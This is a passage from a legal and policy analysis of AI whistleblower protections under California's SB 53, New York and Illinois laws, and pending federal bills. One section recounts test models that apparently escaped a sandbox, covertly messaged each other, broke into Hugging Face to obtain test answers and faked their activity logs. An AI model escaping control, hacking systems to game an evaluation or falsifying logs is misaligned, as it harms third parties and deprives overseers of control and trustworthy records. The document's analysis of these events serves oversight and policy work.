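In the chemical-plant example, these duties require the developer, if it is large and ran the test under its framework, to publish a summary of the result by the day it releases the model. It may redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted version for five years. If the published summary leaves out the bad result without explanation, the engineer has a violation to report.

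LawAI points out that the Act does not require a company to warn the state about every catastrophic danger it finds. If a large developer discovers one in an unreleased model and no incident has occurred, the state may learn of it only from the developer's next summary of internal risks. These summaries are normally due every three months. The Act's ban on misleading statements also exempts those that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

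A large frontier developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. If the company in the earlier example hides a test result, lies about it and ignores its own framework, and pays the maximum for all three violations, the reporting probability needed to deter it falls only from 98% to 94%. The penalty section does not apply to smaller frontier developers, but they still break the law if they hide an incident, so their employees can report it with legal protection.

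### Which companies meet the tests

A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. If 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips each sustained 400 trillion operations a second, they would reach that number in 29 days. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

On January 26, 2026, LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. That list is now much too short. Developers rarely publish their computing totals, so any newer list involves some guesswork, but Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have almost certainly all passed the threshold with their latest models. Meta probably has too. Anthropic evidently expected the law to apply to it, since it published a framework for complying with SB 53 in December 2025.

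All five also pass the revenue test, which is based on revenue in the previous calendar year, including that of affiliates. Google counts as part of Alphabet, and xAI as part of SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft have enough revenue, but it is less clear whether they have trained a large enough model themselves. A well-funded start-up with many chips but little revenue could be a frontier developer without being a large frontier developer.

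The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to these definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that.

### Two tiers of protection

California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5, protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law, including a violation of SB 53, and SB 53 expressly preserves that right for people who are not covered employees. A salesperson is therefore protected if she tells the attorney general that the company hid a critical safety incident. LawAI notes that employees are now protected when they correct a developer's false statements about its safety framework, but only if they go to the authorities rather than the public.

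When a catastrophic risk breaks no law, SB 53 protects only covered employees who report it. Suppose a safety researcher and a product engineer at the same developer both see that a model can evade the company's controls. The company has published everything the law requires, and no incident has occurred. If both warn the attorney general, SB 53 protects the researcher but probably not the engineer.

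### Who counts as a covered employee

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Coverage therefore depends on a person's job rather than on what she knows. The definition also excludes contractors, including outside firms that a developer hires to evaluate its models.

LawAI says "responsible" could be read narrowly to cover only the safety team, or only the part of it that works on catastrophic risks. It could also be read broadly to cover everyone with some responsibility for information security, because one kind of critical safety incident is the theft of a model. LawAI thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but no court has settled the question, so an employee has to guess whether she is covered before she reports.

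The notice of rights that developers must give covered employees may help an employee show that she is covered. If the company sends her the notice in a yearly letter, it will struggle to argue later that she was not covered. A poster is much weaker evidence because everyone in the workplace can see it, whether or not they are covered.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

A covered employee who reports a danger that breaks no law must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, and that this danger results from a catastrophic risk. The second condition is harder to meet because the definition of catastrophic risk has several parts.

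The harm must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Deaths and serious injuries count together, so 10 deaths and 41 serious injuries are enough. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. An attack that destroyed financial data worth $2 billion would reach the threshold, but the employee would still have to show that it endangered public health or safety.

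The harm must also arise from a single incident. Suppose a model is likely to carry out 40 separate ransomware attacks on hospitals over a year, each causing three deaths. The attacks would kill 120 people in total, but the company could argue that no single incident would kill more than three. A court might instead treat all the attacks as a single incident.

The incident must involve a model doing one of three things:

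- providing expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

In the chemical-plant example, the danger therefore fits the second description if the model attacks the plant on its own, but not if a criminal directs each step, however many people might die. The engineer could argue that releasing toxic gas from a plant amounts to releasing a chemical weapon, but that theory is untested.

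The definition also excludes three kinds of risk. The first is risk from information that is already publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. The second is risk from lawful activity of the federal government. The third is risk of harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

The risk an employee reports must be "foreseeable and material", but the Act sets no minimum probability, so the employee does not have to show that a disaster is likely. This helps someone with good evidence of a small chance of disaster, but it also makes it hard to predict whether a report will be protected. LawAI worries that the difficulty of estimating such risks will discourage people from reporting.

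### What counts as a critical safety incident

The definition of a critical safety incident determines both what a company must report and who is a covered employee. There are four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
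3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

That definition applies to the company's duty to report. SB 53's whistleblower rules use a second version, in the Labor Code, where the first kind also includes incidents that cause only property damage or loss. If a foreign government steals a model and nobody is hurt, SB 53 probably does not require the company to report the theft, but the people who guard against such thefts still have a good claim to be covered employees. The Labor Code version also applies to all of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those below the computing threshold.

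Deception is the only kind of incident that a company must report before anyone has been harmed. This became important in July 2026.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models the company was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. An internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release was mainly responsible. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure how well they could exploit software flaws. It had not given them internet access, but they could use an internal service that supplied software packages.

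On May 12, two months before the break-in, a model in training left a note on the package service asking other models for a missing file. By May 26, models had found a way to reach the internet through the same service. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May. On July 4, heavy traffic from the models knocked the service out. Security staff rebuilt it, which removed the models' messages, and the tests resumed. OpenAI says the leaders handling the outage did not know about the improvised message board or how significant the models' communication was.

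By July 8 the models had regained internet access and started exchanging messages again. They then searched for answers to their test. Over the next few days they used exposed login details and previously unknown software flaws to enter Hugging Face's systems. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19, its staff connected it to the intrusion the next day, and the company publicly disclosed its role on July 21.

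OpenAI disclosed its involvement quickly once it understood what had happened. It is harder to judge the weeks before that, when some employees had seen warning signs and others continued with the tests. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behaviour with OpenAI's permission, but Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that they had agreed not to examine how well the company responded to what it knew.

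At a legislative hearing on August 10, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. That is clearly right for the kinds of incident that require death, injury or catastrophic harm. It is less clear for the kind that involves deception, because Mission Local reports that, according to METR, the models faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like a deceptive technique for defeating monitoring.

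SB 53's exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI's was designed to measure hacking ability. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion too broadly when it says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The state has a better argument on the remaining condition, that the deception demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, because stealing test answers is far from killing 50 people. But models that can secretly cooperate to break into another company might do much more harm with a different goal, and OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot".

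### Would SB 53 have protected a warning?

An OpenAI engineer whose job included keeping test models isolated would have had a good claim to be a covered employee. If she had seen the models reach the internet in late May and warned the attorney general that they would soon break into another company, the danger she reported would also have been of a kind the law covers, since it involved both a cyberattack without human oversight and escape from the developer's control.

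The size of the harm would have been her main problem. A break-in at Hugging Face would not, on its own, threaten 50 people or $1 billion of property, so SB 53 probably would not have protected her for accurately predicting it. The law would have been more likely to protect her if she had warned, with test results to support it, that the same models might get into hospitals or power stations, even though that did not happen.

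If OpenAI was breaking a promise in its framework, for example by failing to contain models as the framework required, she could also have reported a violation of law, regardless of her role or the size of the danger. This makes detailed frameworks useful to whistleblowers, and gives companies a reason to keep theirs vague.

If a contractor had given the same warning, neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 would have protected him unless a court decided that he was really an employee. If he had worked in New York, section 740 would have been a better basis for a claim, because it covers independent contractors and does not set a minimum number of casualties.

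Finally, suppose an employee in another department learned in early August that OpenAI had not reported the incident to the Office of Emergency Services. If the company discovered a critical safety incident on July 19, its 15 days to report ran out on August 3. She could report a missed deadline without being a covered employee, as long as she had reasonable cause to believe that OpenAI had to report the incident. The faked logs gave her a respectable argument for that belief, even if it was wrong. Her position weakened on August 10, when the Office said that the law did not require a report. That view does not bind a court, but an employer would certainly cite it.

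### How the bill narrowed

SB 53 succeeded a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most powerful models to take reasonable precautions, pay for outside audits and be able to shut their models down. It would also have protected whistleblowers from retaliation, including contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the relevant risks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He then convened the group that produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which recommended whistleblower protection.

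Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025. Early drafts would have protected employees generally, and some contractors, for reporting catastrophic dangers. That July he proposed adding the transparency duties and strengthening the whistleblower terms (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). An analysis for a California Assembly committee still called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch".

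The most important changes for whistleblowers came on September 5, a few days before the final votes, when the Assembly substantially rewrote the bill. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) found that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. Contractors lost protection for reporting dangers that broke no law, and only people with particular safety duties kept it. Not every change to the bill favoured the industry, since the casualty threshold fell from 100 people in early drafts to 50 in the final version.

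Nobody has fully explained the late changes. Letters obtained by the San Francisco Public Press show that opponents had objected strongly to the early whistleblower provisions. When the newspaper asked Wiener why the terms changed, he said he could not recall the details from the hectic end of the session, and a spokesperson later declined to identify who had taken part. The timing suggests that the narrower terms were among the concessions needed to pass the bill, but the letters do not prove it.

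### Specialists and everyone else

Critics argue that the law protects too few people. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credited the law with protecting internal reports and requiring companies to tell workers about their rights, but found its protections inadequate. Excluding contractors is especially hard to justify, because a developer may hire them specifically to look for dangerous behaviour. The high threshold is also a problem, because an employee has to estimate how many casualties a new technology could cause before she knows whether the law protects her.

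LawAI notes in defence of the narrower coverage that the people responsible for handling critical safety incidents are probably best placed to assess the risks, so their reports should be better informed. This is reasonable, because a regulator with a small staff could waste weeks on a mistaken report like the one about the replica hospital server.

But SB 53 already requires reasonable cause, which excludes most poorly informed reports. Limiting protection to certain jobs as well excludes people who would have made sound reports. If only five of the 20 insiders in the earlier example are covered and the rest stay silent, the chance of a report falls from 50% to 16%, the same as if the company had told only those five.

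The OpenAI incident is also evidence against relying on specialists. The team that noticed the models' forbidden internet access in late May had information that the leaders of the July security response lacked. OpenAI has not said what that team's job was, and the team's members may well have been covered employees. Still, people can know about a hazard without being in charge of dealing with it, and a law that bases coverage on responsibility may not protect them.

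A broader defence of SB 53 is that it was a sensible first step. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, argues that regulation should start with mandatory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, similarly see the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy, but conclude that California must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Both arguments are more persuasive for the limited duties on companies than for the limited protection of employees, since it seems strange for a law meant to gather evidence to discourage some of the people who have it.

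### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and the legislature amended in 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but its reporting deadline is 72 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), the RAISE Act also differs from SB 53 in exempting universities and in covering only models developed or operated at least partly in New York.

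Unlike SB 53, the RAISE Act has no whistleblower terms of its own, but section 740 already protects New York workers, whatever their job title, who report dangers that break no law. The RAISE Act adds to the violations they can report, so after January an AI worker in New York will usually have better protection than one doing the same work in San Francisco.

Illinois enacted SB 315 in 2026, and AEI groups it with the California and New York laws as a measure on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It probably takes effect on January 1, 2027, the default date for Illinois laws that pass in the spring. Even without SB 315, the Illinois Whistleblower Act has since January 2025 protected employees, including AI workers, who tell a government agency or a supervisor, in good faith, about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The Act is broader than California's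 law but narrower than New York's, because it does not generally cover independent contractors.

All three states let developers meet some of their duties by following substantially equivalent federal standards, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains. In California, this applies to incident reporting. If a developer chooses a state-approved federal standard and then fails to meet it, it violates SB 53, so employees would still have a violation to report.

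### Use and enforcement so far

No penalty under SB 53 or retaliation lawsuit based on it has become public. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the OpenAI incident. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how often employees have reported under SB 53, because the act exempts their reports from the state's public-records law, partly to protect sensitive information. From January 1, 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual report with anonymised totals of these reports, and the Office of Emergency Services must do the same for critical safety incidents. A low total could mean that little has gone wrong or that employees are afraid to report.

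California may soon expand the law. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked the state in August to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) describes recommendations Newsom released on November 18 for mandatory safety standards, independent testing, wider incident reporting and an emergency power to shut down dangerous models. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after he takes office in January.

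New duties of this kind would help whistleblowers even if the legislature did not change the definition of a covered employee. For example, if a developer had to report every escape from a test environment, any employee could report a failure to do so without having to predict how many people the next escape might kill. Contractors would still need the legislature to change the whistleblower provisions themselves.

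## Federal bills to protect AI whistleblowers

Congress has never passed a whistleblower law for AI workers. The leading proposal, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (AWPA), would cover many more people than SB 53 and would let them report dangers far smaller than a catastrophe. A House proposal, the Great American AI Act, would make developers disclose risks to the federal government, but it would protect fewer kinds of report and suspend some state AI laws for three years.

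### Who the AWPA covers

The U.S. Senate bill would protect employees and independent contractors, both current and former, whatever their job title. A salesperson or a self-employed red-teamer would have the same rights as the head of safety.

Covering contractors could noticeably raise the chance of a report. Suppose eight of the 20 insiders in the earlier example are contractors, and each insider has a 3.4% chance of reporting. If the law protects only employees and the contractors stay silent, the chance of at least one report falls from 50% to 34%.

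The bill also applies to almost any business that pays people for work, regardless of its revenue or computing power. It could protect a nurse who reports that her hospital's diagnostic model is missing strokes. SB 53 would not protect her, because her employer has never trained a frontier model.

People whom the company does not pay directly are in a weaker position. The bill defines an employer as someone who "pays any compensation" to the worker, which seems to leave out unpaid advisers. An evaluator at an outside testing firm is that firm's employee, so the firm could not fire her for a report. But the AI developer pays the firm, not her, and might be able to retaliate by canceling the firm's contract. A company might also argue that it no longer "pays" a former employee. That argument should fail, because the bill expressly covers former employees and accepting the argument would make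 that coverage pointless.

### Security lapses

A worker could report an "AI security vulnerability", a lapse in security that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire a state-of-the-art AI system, even if nothing has been stolen. For example, an engineer who finds that hundreds of colleagues can download a new model's weights without approval could report it without estimating how many deaths a theft might lead to.

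The definition covers only flaws that let someone acquire a model, so a flaw that only allows misuse, such as a prompt that defeats the model's safeguards, would not count. It also covers only systems comparable to the state of the art at the time. An 18-month-old model may fall outside it, even if the model could still help someone build a weapon. In either case, the worker would have to show an "AI violation" instead.

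### Violations of federal law

An AI violation can be a breach of federal law "related to or committed during" the development, deployment or use of AI. This broad wording would cover a false statement to the Army about a model's security tests and, read literally, might cover embezzlement by someone on a training team.

Breaking a state law is not by itself an AI violation. A developer that hides a critical safety incident from California officials breaks SB 53, but an employee in Texas who told a member of Congress about it would, to be protected, need to show that the company had also broken a federal law or mishandled a danger.

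### Dangers the company is still addressing

An AI violation can also be a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. This provision applies even if no law forbids the company's conduct, and it sets no minimum number of casualties. An engineer who warned in May 2026 that OpenAI's test models might break into another company would have had a much better claim under it than under SB 53.

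The AWPA's wording requires a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, so an employee may have to show that the company handled the danger badly. Descriptions of the bill tend to simplify this provision. Sayidali and colleagues, for example, describe it as protecting employees who disclose such a danger, which is how the Whistleblower Protection Act works for federal employees.

In the chemical-plant example, the company releases the model on schedule without a fix, which is easy to call a failure to respond appropriately. Suppose it instead postpones the release and assigns ten engineers to the problem. If the engineer who ran the tests writes to a regulator two days later, the bill probably does not protect her, because the company is apparently handling the danger well. If the company then releases the model with a filter that stops only 60% of attacks in tests, she has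 a good argument that its response was inadequate.

The bill protects the engineer if she reasonably believes that the conduct she reports is an AI violation, even if she is mistaken. She can be mistaken about the company's response as well as the danger. If another team fixed the problem on Thursday and nobody told her, she could still be protected when she reports it on Friday. This gives a company a good reason to tell the people who find hazards what it is doing about them.

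It also gives the company an easy way to create doubt. A manager can open an investigation, promise an answer soon and later argue that nobody could reasonably have believed the company was failing to respond. The bill sets no deadline for a response and does not define "appropriately". A court would probably consider how soon the harm could occur, since a month of study might be sensible for an unreleased model but reckless for one customers already use.

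The wording may also fail to protect the first employee to notice a danger. When she tells her manager, the company has not yet had a chance to respond, so there may not yet be a failure for her to report. If the manager fires her immediately, the company could argue that her warning was not about an AI violation. She could reply that the company had already failed by building the model without adequate safeguards, or that Congress cannot have meant to protect only a second warning. A court might well agree, but an employee should not have to rely on such arguments to be protected when she raises a concern with her manager.

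One argument for requiring some failure before an employee goes to the government is that safety testers look for dangers all day, and a regulator with a small staff would gain little from hearing about each one while the company was fixing it. That argument does not apply to reports inside the company. Congress could protect internal reports of any substantial and specific danger, and external reports when the employee reasonably believes that the company's response is inadequate. More simply, it could protect both kinds of report whenever the danger exists, as the Whistleblower Protection Act does, and accept that regulators will receive some warnings they don't need.

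### The limit to lawful acts

The AWPA protects a worker from retaliation for "any lawful act" of providing information. An engineer who emails a regulator a test report she received through her work should meet this condition. An engineer who breaks into an executive's account to get the report probably would not, however serious the danger it describes. Giving classified information to an official who is not cleared to see it probably would not meet the condition either.

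Copying files is harder to judge. Sarbanes-Oxley uses the same words, and in *Vannoy v. Celanese* (2011) a Labor Department review board reviewed the case of an employee who had given confidential company information to the Internal Revenue Service. The board returned it to a judge to decide, among other things, whether his conduct had been lawful. In similar disputes, courts have often looked at how much the employee took and whether it related to the report, so copying a dozen relevant pages is much safer than copying a whole server.

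Reporting a danger that isn't illegal is riskier when the report includes trade secrets, because the federal immunity for giving trade secrets to officials applies only to reports of a suspected violation of law. If the engineer gives a regulator a secret testing method to explain such a danger, her employer could argue that the immunity does not apply, that the disclosure was unlawful, and that the AWPA therefore doesn't protect her. She would have good counterarguments, including the AWPA's rule that contracts cannot waive its protections. But Congress could remove the doubt by adding one sentence that extends the immunity to every report the AWPA protects.

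### From a Senate committee to the defence bill

Senator Grassley introduced the AWPA on May 15, 2025, with two other Republicans and three Democrats. MeriTalk reported that California Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, would lead a companion bill in the House.

Grassley chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, but the AWPA went to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, so he could not schedule a vote on it himself. Fourteen months later, in July 2026, the bill was still in that committee, with no recorded hearing or vote.

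Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, had already filed nearly identical protections on June 24 as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. Sayidali and colleagues call this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. They also say the amendment improves on the original by covering contractors, but the original already covered them.

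Senators can easily file amendments, and the Congressional Record (2026) lists this one, number 6115, among more than 230 filed to the defence bill that day. The Senate ordered it to "lie on the table", which means that it is available for a later vote, not that it was rejected.

No vote on the amendment has become public. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the bill passed by the full House with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version. Senators would normally vote on an amendment like this one when the full Senate considers the bill, and the full Senate had evidently not yet passed its own version.

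Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December. The amendment could still become law without a separate vote, because a small group of senior members negotiates the final text and can add provisions that neither chamber has debated. In 2022 and 2024 the Senate never passed its own bill, and the negotiators worked from the committee's version. But the negotiators can just as easily leave a provision out, often without explaining why.

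This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then expires. If the amendment fails, supporters will have to reintroduce the AWPA and start over with a new committee referral.

### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act for public comment. They had not yet introduced it as a bill. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) described the draft as a bipartisan attempt to write existing federal AI programmes into law and set national rules. The draft also covers subjects from school curricula to data-centre cooling.

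The disclosure rules closely resemble SB 53's. The draft would require similar safety frameworks and model reports and set the same deadlines for reporting a critical safety incident, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. Incident reports would go to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that tests AI models, and state attorneys general could choose to receive them too.

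The draft goes further than SB 53 in two ways. It would require large developers to hire an auditor licensed by CAISI to check whether they followed their framework and whether the framework was good enough, and it would set the maximum fine at $1 million a day.

A daily fine could deter much more concealment. In the earlier example, the company saves $50 million by concealing a hazard if nobody reports it. If that concealment breaks the draft's rules for 50 days, the maximum fine is $50 million, and a 50% chance of a report is enough to deter it. After a year, the maximum would be $365 million, and a 12% chance would be enough. With SB 53's maximum fine for a single violation, the chance has to be 98%. Actual fines would often be lower, but even a tenth of the daily maximum would total $36.5 million after a year.

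The whistleblower section is weaker because it would protect employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law, but not those who report a danger that breaks no law. Trahan's office describes the protection even more narrowly, as covering reports of violations of "federal AI law". If the final wording matched that description, the section might not protect someone who reported that a developer had lied to its investors, though securities law could.

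Obernolte agreed to lead a bill that protects reports of dangers that break no law, but a year later he co-wrote a draft that does not. The change may have been part of the compromise with Trahan, or an oversight. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that Trahan's office has signalled it may be willing to fix the problem.

Bullock calls the lack of effective whistleblower protection a serious defect. He argues that the section adds little because state laws, including California's, already protect people who report violations. That is largely true for employees, but California's general whistleblower statute does not cover independent contractors, so the draft would give contractors there a right they currently lack.

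The AWPA would make more people willing to report, but it requires no disclosure and sets no penalty for concealment. The draft Great American AI Act would make concealment expensive through fines, but it would do little for an engineer who sees a danger that breaks no law. Combining the AWPA's protections with the draft's fines would probably deter more concealment than either would alone.

### What preemption would do to SB 53

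For three years, the draft would preempt (override) state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development covers work done before deployment, such as training the model and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still enforce generally applicable laws and laws on how people use or deploy AI, and people could still sue under common law, for example for negligence. The AWPA has no preemption clause, so its protections would add to those in SB 53.

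The draft would probably override most of SB 53's disclosure duties. Its critics and supporters largely agree that it would displace the main requirements of the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws, and the duty to publish a safety framework is the clearest case. California might be able to keep part of its incident-reporting duty, because an incident involving a released model happens after deployment.

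This would have a limited effect on whistleblowers. California's general whistleblower statute should survive because it applies to every industry, and it already protects reports of federal violations. An engineer in San Francisco who discovered that her employer had hidden a critical safety incident could still safely tell the attorney general, though she would be reporting a breach of the new federal duty rather than of SB 53.

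Bullock does not address SB 53's employment protections. They apply only to frontier developers, so a company could argue that they are not general laws and that California adopted them to influence how companies build models. The state could answer that they regulate how a company treats its staff, which is not part of developing a model.

California seems to have the better argument. Bullock expects courts to look at what a state law does, not just at its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), for example, the Supreme Court struck down part of a California law that banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk. The Court held that the sales ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which federal law prevented the state from doing. Bullock thinks the draft would similarly preempt laws that a company can obey only by changing how it develops models,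 but a company can obey a ban on retaliation without changing its training runs.

An older case supports the same conclusion. Vera English, a laboratory technician at a nuclear-fuel plant in North Carolina, complained about radioactive contamination and lost her job. She sued her employer, General Electric, under state law for emotional distress, and the company argued that federal nuclear-safety law preempted the claim. In *English v. General Electric* (1990), the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It accepted that such lawsuits might affect a company's safety decisions but considered the effect too indirect for preemption. The case did not involve an express preemption clause like the draft's, so it helps California but is not decisive.

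If the employment protections survived, they would be narrower. They would still protect a covered employee who reported a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, because the Labor Code has its own definitions. But SB 53 also protects reports that a company has broken the act's safety rules, and that protection would have little effect once the company no longer had to follow those rules.

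One sentence in the draft exempting state laws against retaliation could settle the matter. Without it, an employee at a frontier developer would have to risk her job on a court's reading of a phrase that, according to Bullock, appears in no existing preemption statute.

### The argument over one national standard

Supporters of preemption, including Obernolte, argue that companies should not have to follow different rules in different states. A developer trains a model once and sells it in every state, so the strictest state can in effect regulate the whole country. A national rule would also cover workers outside the few states that have passed frontier AI laws. The draft is more careful than a ban on all state AI laws because it lets states regulate how AI is used.

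The burden of complying with different state laws is still fairly small. Bullock says that the transparency requirements in California, New York and Illinois are substantially identical, and all three states let companies meet some duties through equivalent federal standards. The laws do differ, for example in New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, but a large developer can easily follow the stricter rule everywhere. The argument for uniform rules will become stronger if states adopt conflicting safety standards.

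Bullock's case for a federal law depends more on what the federal government can do. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. Trahan has cited Mythos as her reason for working on the draft. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force another Anthropic model, Fable 5, off the market. Bullock argues that the government was improvising, using legal powers meant for other purposes and giving the company no due process. He wants Congress to create a proper system before the next emergency, because an agency needs years to build expertise.

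He also thinks federal rules could make disclosure more meaningful. SB 53 lets xAI comply with a framework that, in Bullock's words, describes its practices only in "cursory and general terms". The draft would let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for such documents. This would help whistleblowers as well as readers, because employees need specific commitments to point to when they report that their company has violated its framework.

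But Bullock opposes the draft as written, mainly because he thinks it would preempt far more than SB 53. He expects it to displace parts of a Texas law against building AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material, along with California's rules on disclosing training data. It might also displace child-safety laws that a chatbot company could obey only by training its model differently. Worse, in his view, it would block stronger state laws that legislatures might otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029, such as the mandatory safety standards that Governor Newsom proposed in November.

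Bullock would keep the federal rules, protect reports of substantial and specific dangers, and specify what happens when an audit finds a developer's precautions inadequate. He would also narrow preemption to the subjects the federal law covers, so that states would give up their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports in exchange for federal ones. This is a sensible trade if the federal government enforces its rules. Bullock admits it might not, since Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been sceptical about AI safety concerns, but he thinks having the legal powers in place would still be useful.

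Others object to more than the draft's preemption clause. A House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment", and a safety group said it does too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock finds the first criticism odd, because nobody has introduced a stronger federal framework.

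Opponents of preemption have won the main votes so far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Republican co-sponsor of the AWPA, that removed a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025) records. That December, MeriTalk reported that negotiators had left preemption, which President Trump supported, out of the annual defence bill. Those proposals offered much less federal regulation in return than the 2026 draft does, so their defeats are an imperfect guide to its chances.

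Industry has reasons to dislike both proposals. Under the draft, large developers would have to pay for audits, might owe fees to CAISI, and could face much larger fines than California's. The AWPA would affect many more businesses, including those that merely use AI, and would let an employee sue after a disagreement about whether the company had responded "appropriately" to a danger. Fear of such lawsuits is reasonable, but the bill would make a company liable only for punishing an employee for her report, not for releasing a risky model or rejecting her advice.

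### The FRONTIER Act

House members introduced another AI bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), in July 2026. In late August it was still waiting for a markup, the meeting at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted a markup in September and wanted to add rules on containing AI models in response to the break-in at Hugging Face.

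There is no clear sign that the FRONTIER Act protects whistleblowers. In August, Sayidali and colleagues credited the AWPA, the defence-bill amendment and, to a lesser extent, the Great American AI Act with progress on whistleblower protection, but did not include the FRONTIER Act. The omission is only indirect evidence, and a committee could add such protections.

A containment rule would help whistleblowers even if the bill never mentioned them, because it would give them a violation to report, as would the new duties proposed in California. If Congress passed the AWPA, the law would protect such reports nationwide.

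| Law or bill | Whom it protects | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Covered employees of frontier developers | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 |
| AWPA (not passed) | Current and former employees and independent contractors of almost any business | A security lapse that could let someone acquire advanced AI, a violation of federal law involving AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger |
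| Great American AI Act (June 2026 draft) | Employees and independent contractors of AI companies | A violation of federal law, perhaps only of federal AI law |
| FRONTIER Act (introduced July 2026) | No known whistleblower terms | No known whistleblower terms |

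## Where reports go and what recipients can do

SB 53 lets a covered employee take a report to someone inside her company or to the government. Her choice affects who can learn her name, who can demand the company's records and whether anyone can make the company fix the hazard.

### The internal process at large developers

SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to provide a "reasonable internal process" for covered employees to anonymously report the catastrophic dangers and violations that the law covers. Covered employees are those responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents. Smaller frontier developers do not have to provide this process, but they also may not retaliate against covered employees.

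Suppose a covered engineer at a large developer reports that its new model can, on its own, take control of a chemical plant's safety systems. Under the statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, the company must then:

- update her every month on its investigation and on what it has done in response;
- share her report and its response with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except for any officer or director she has accused of wrongdoing.

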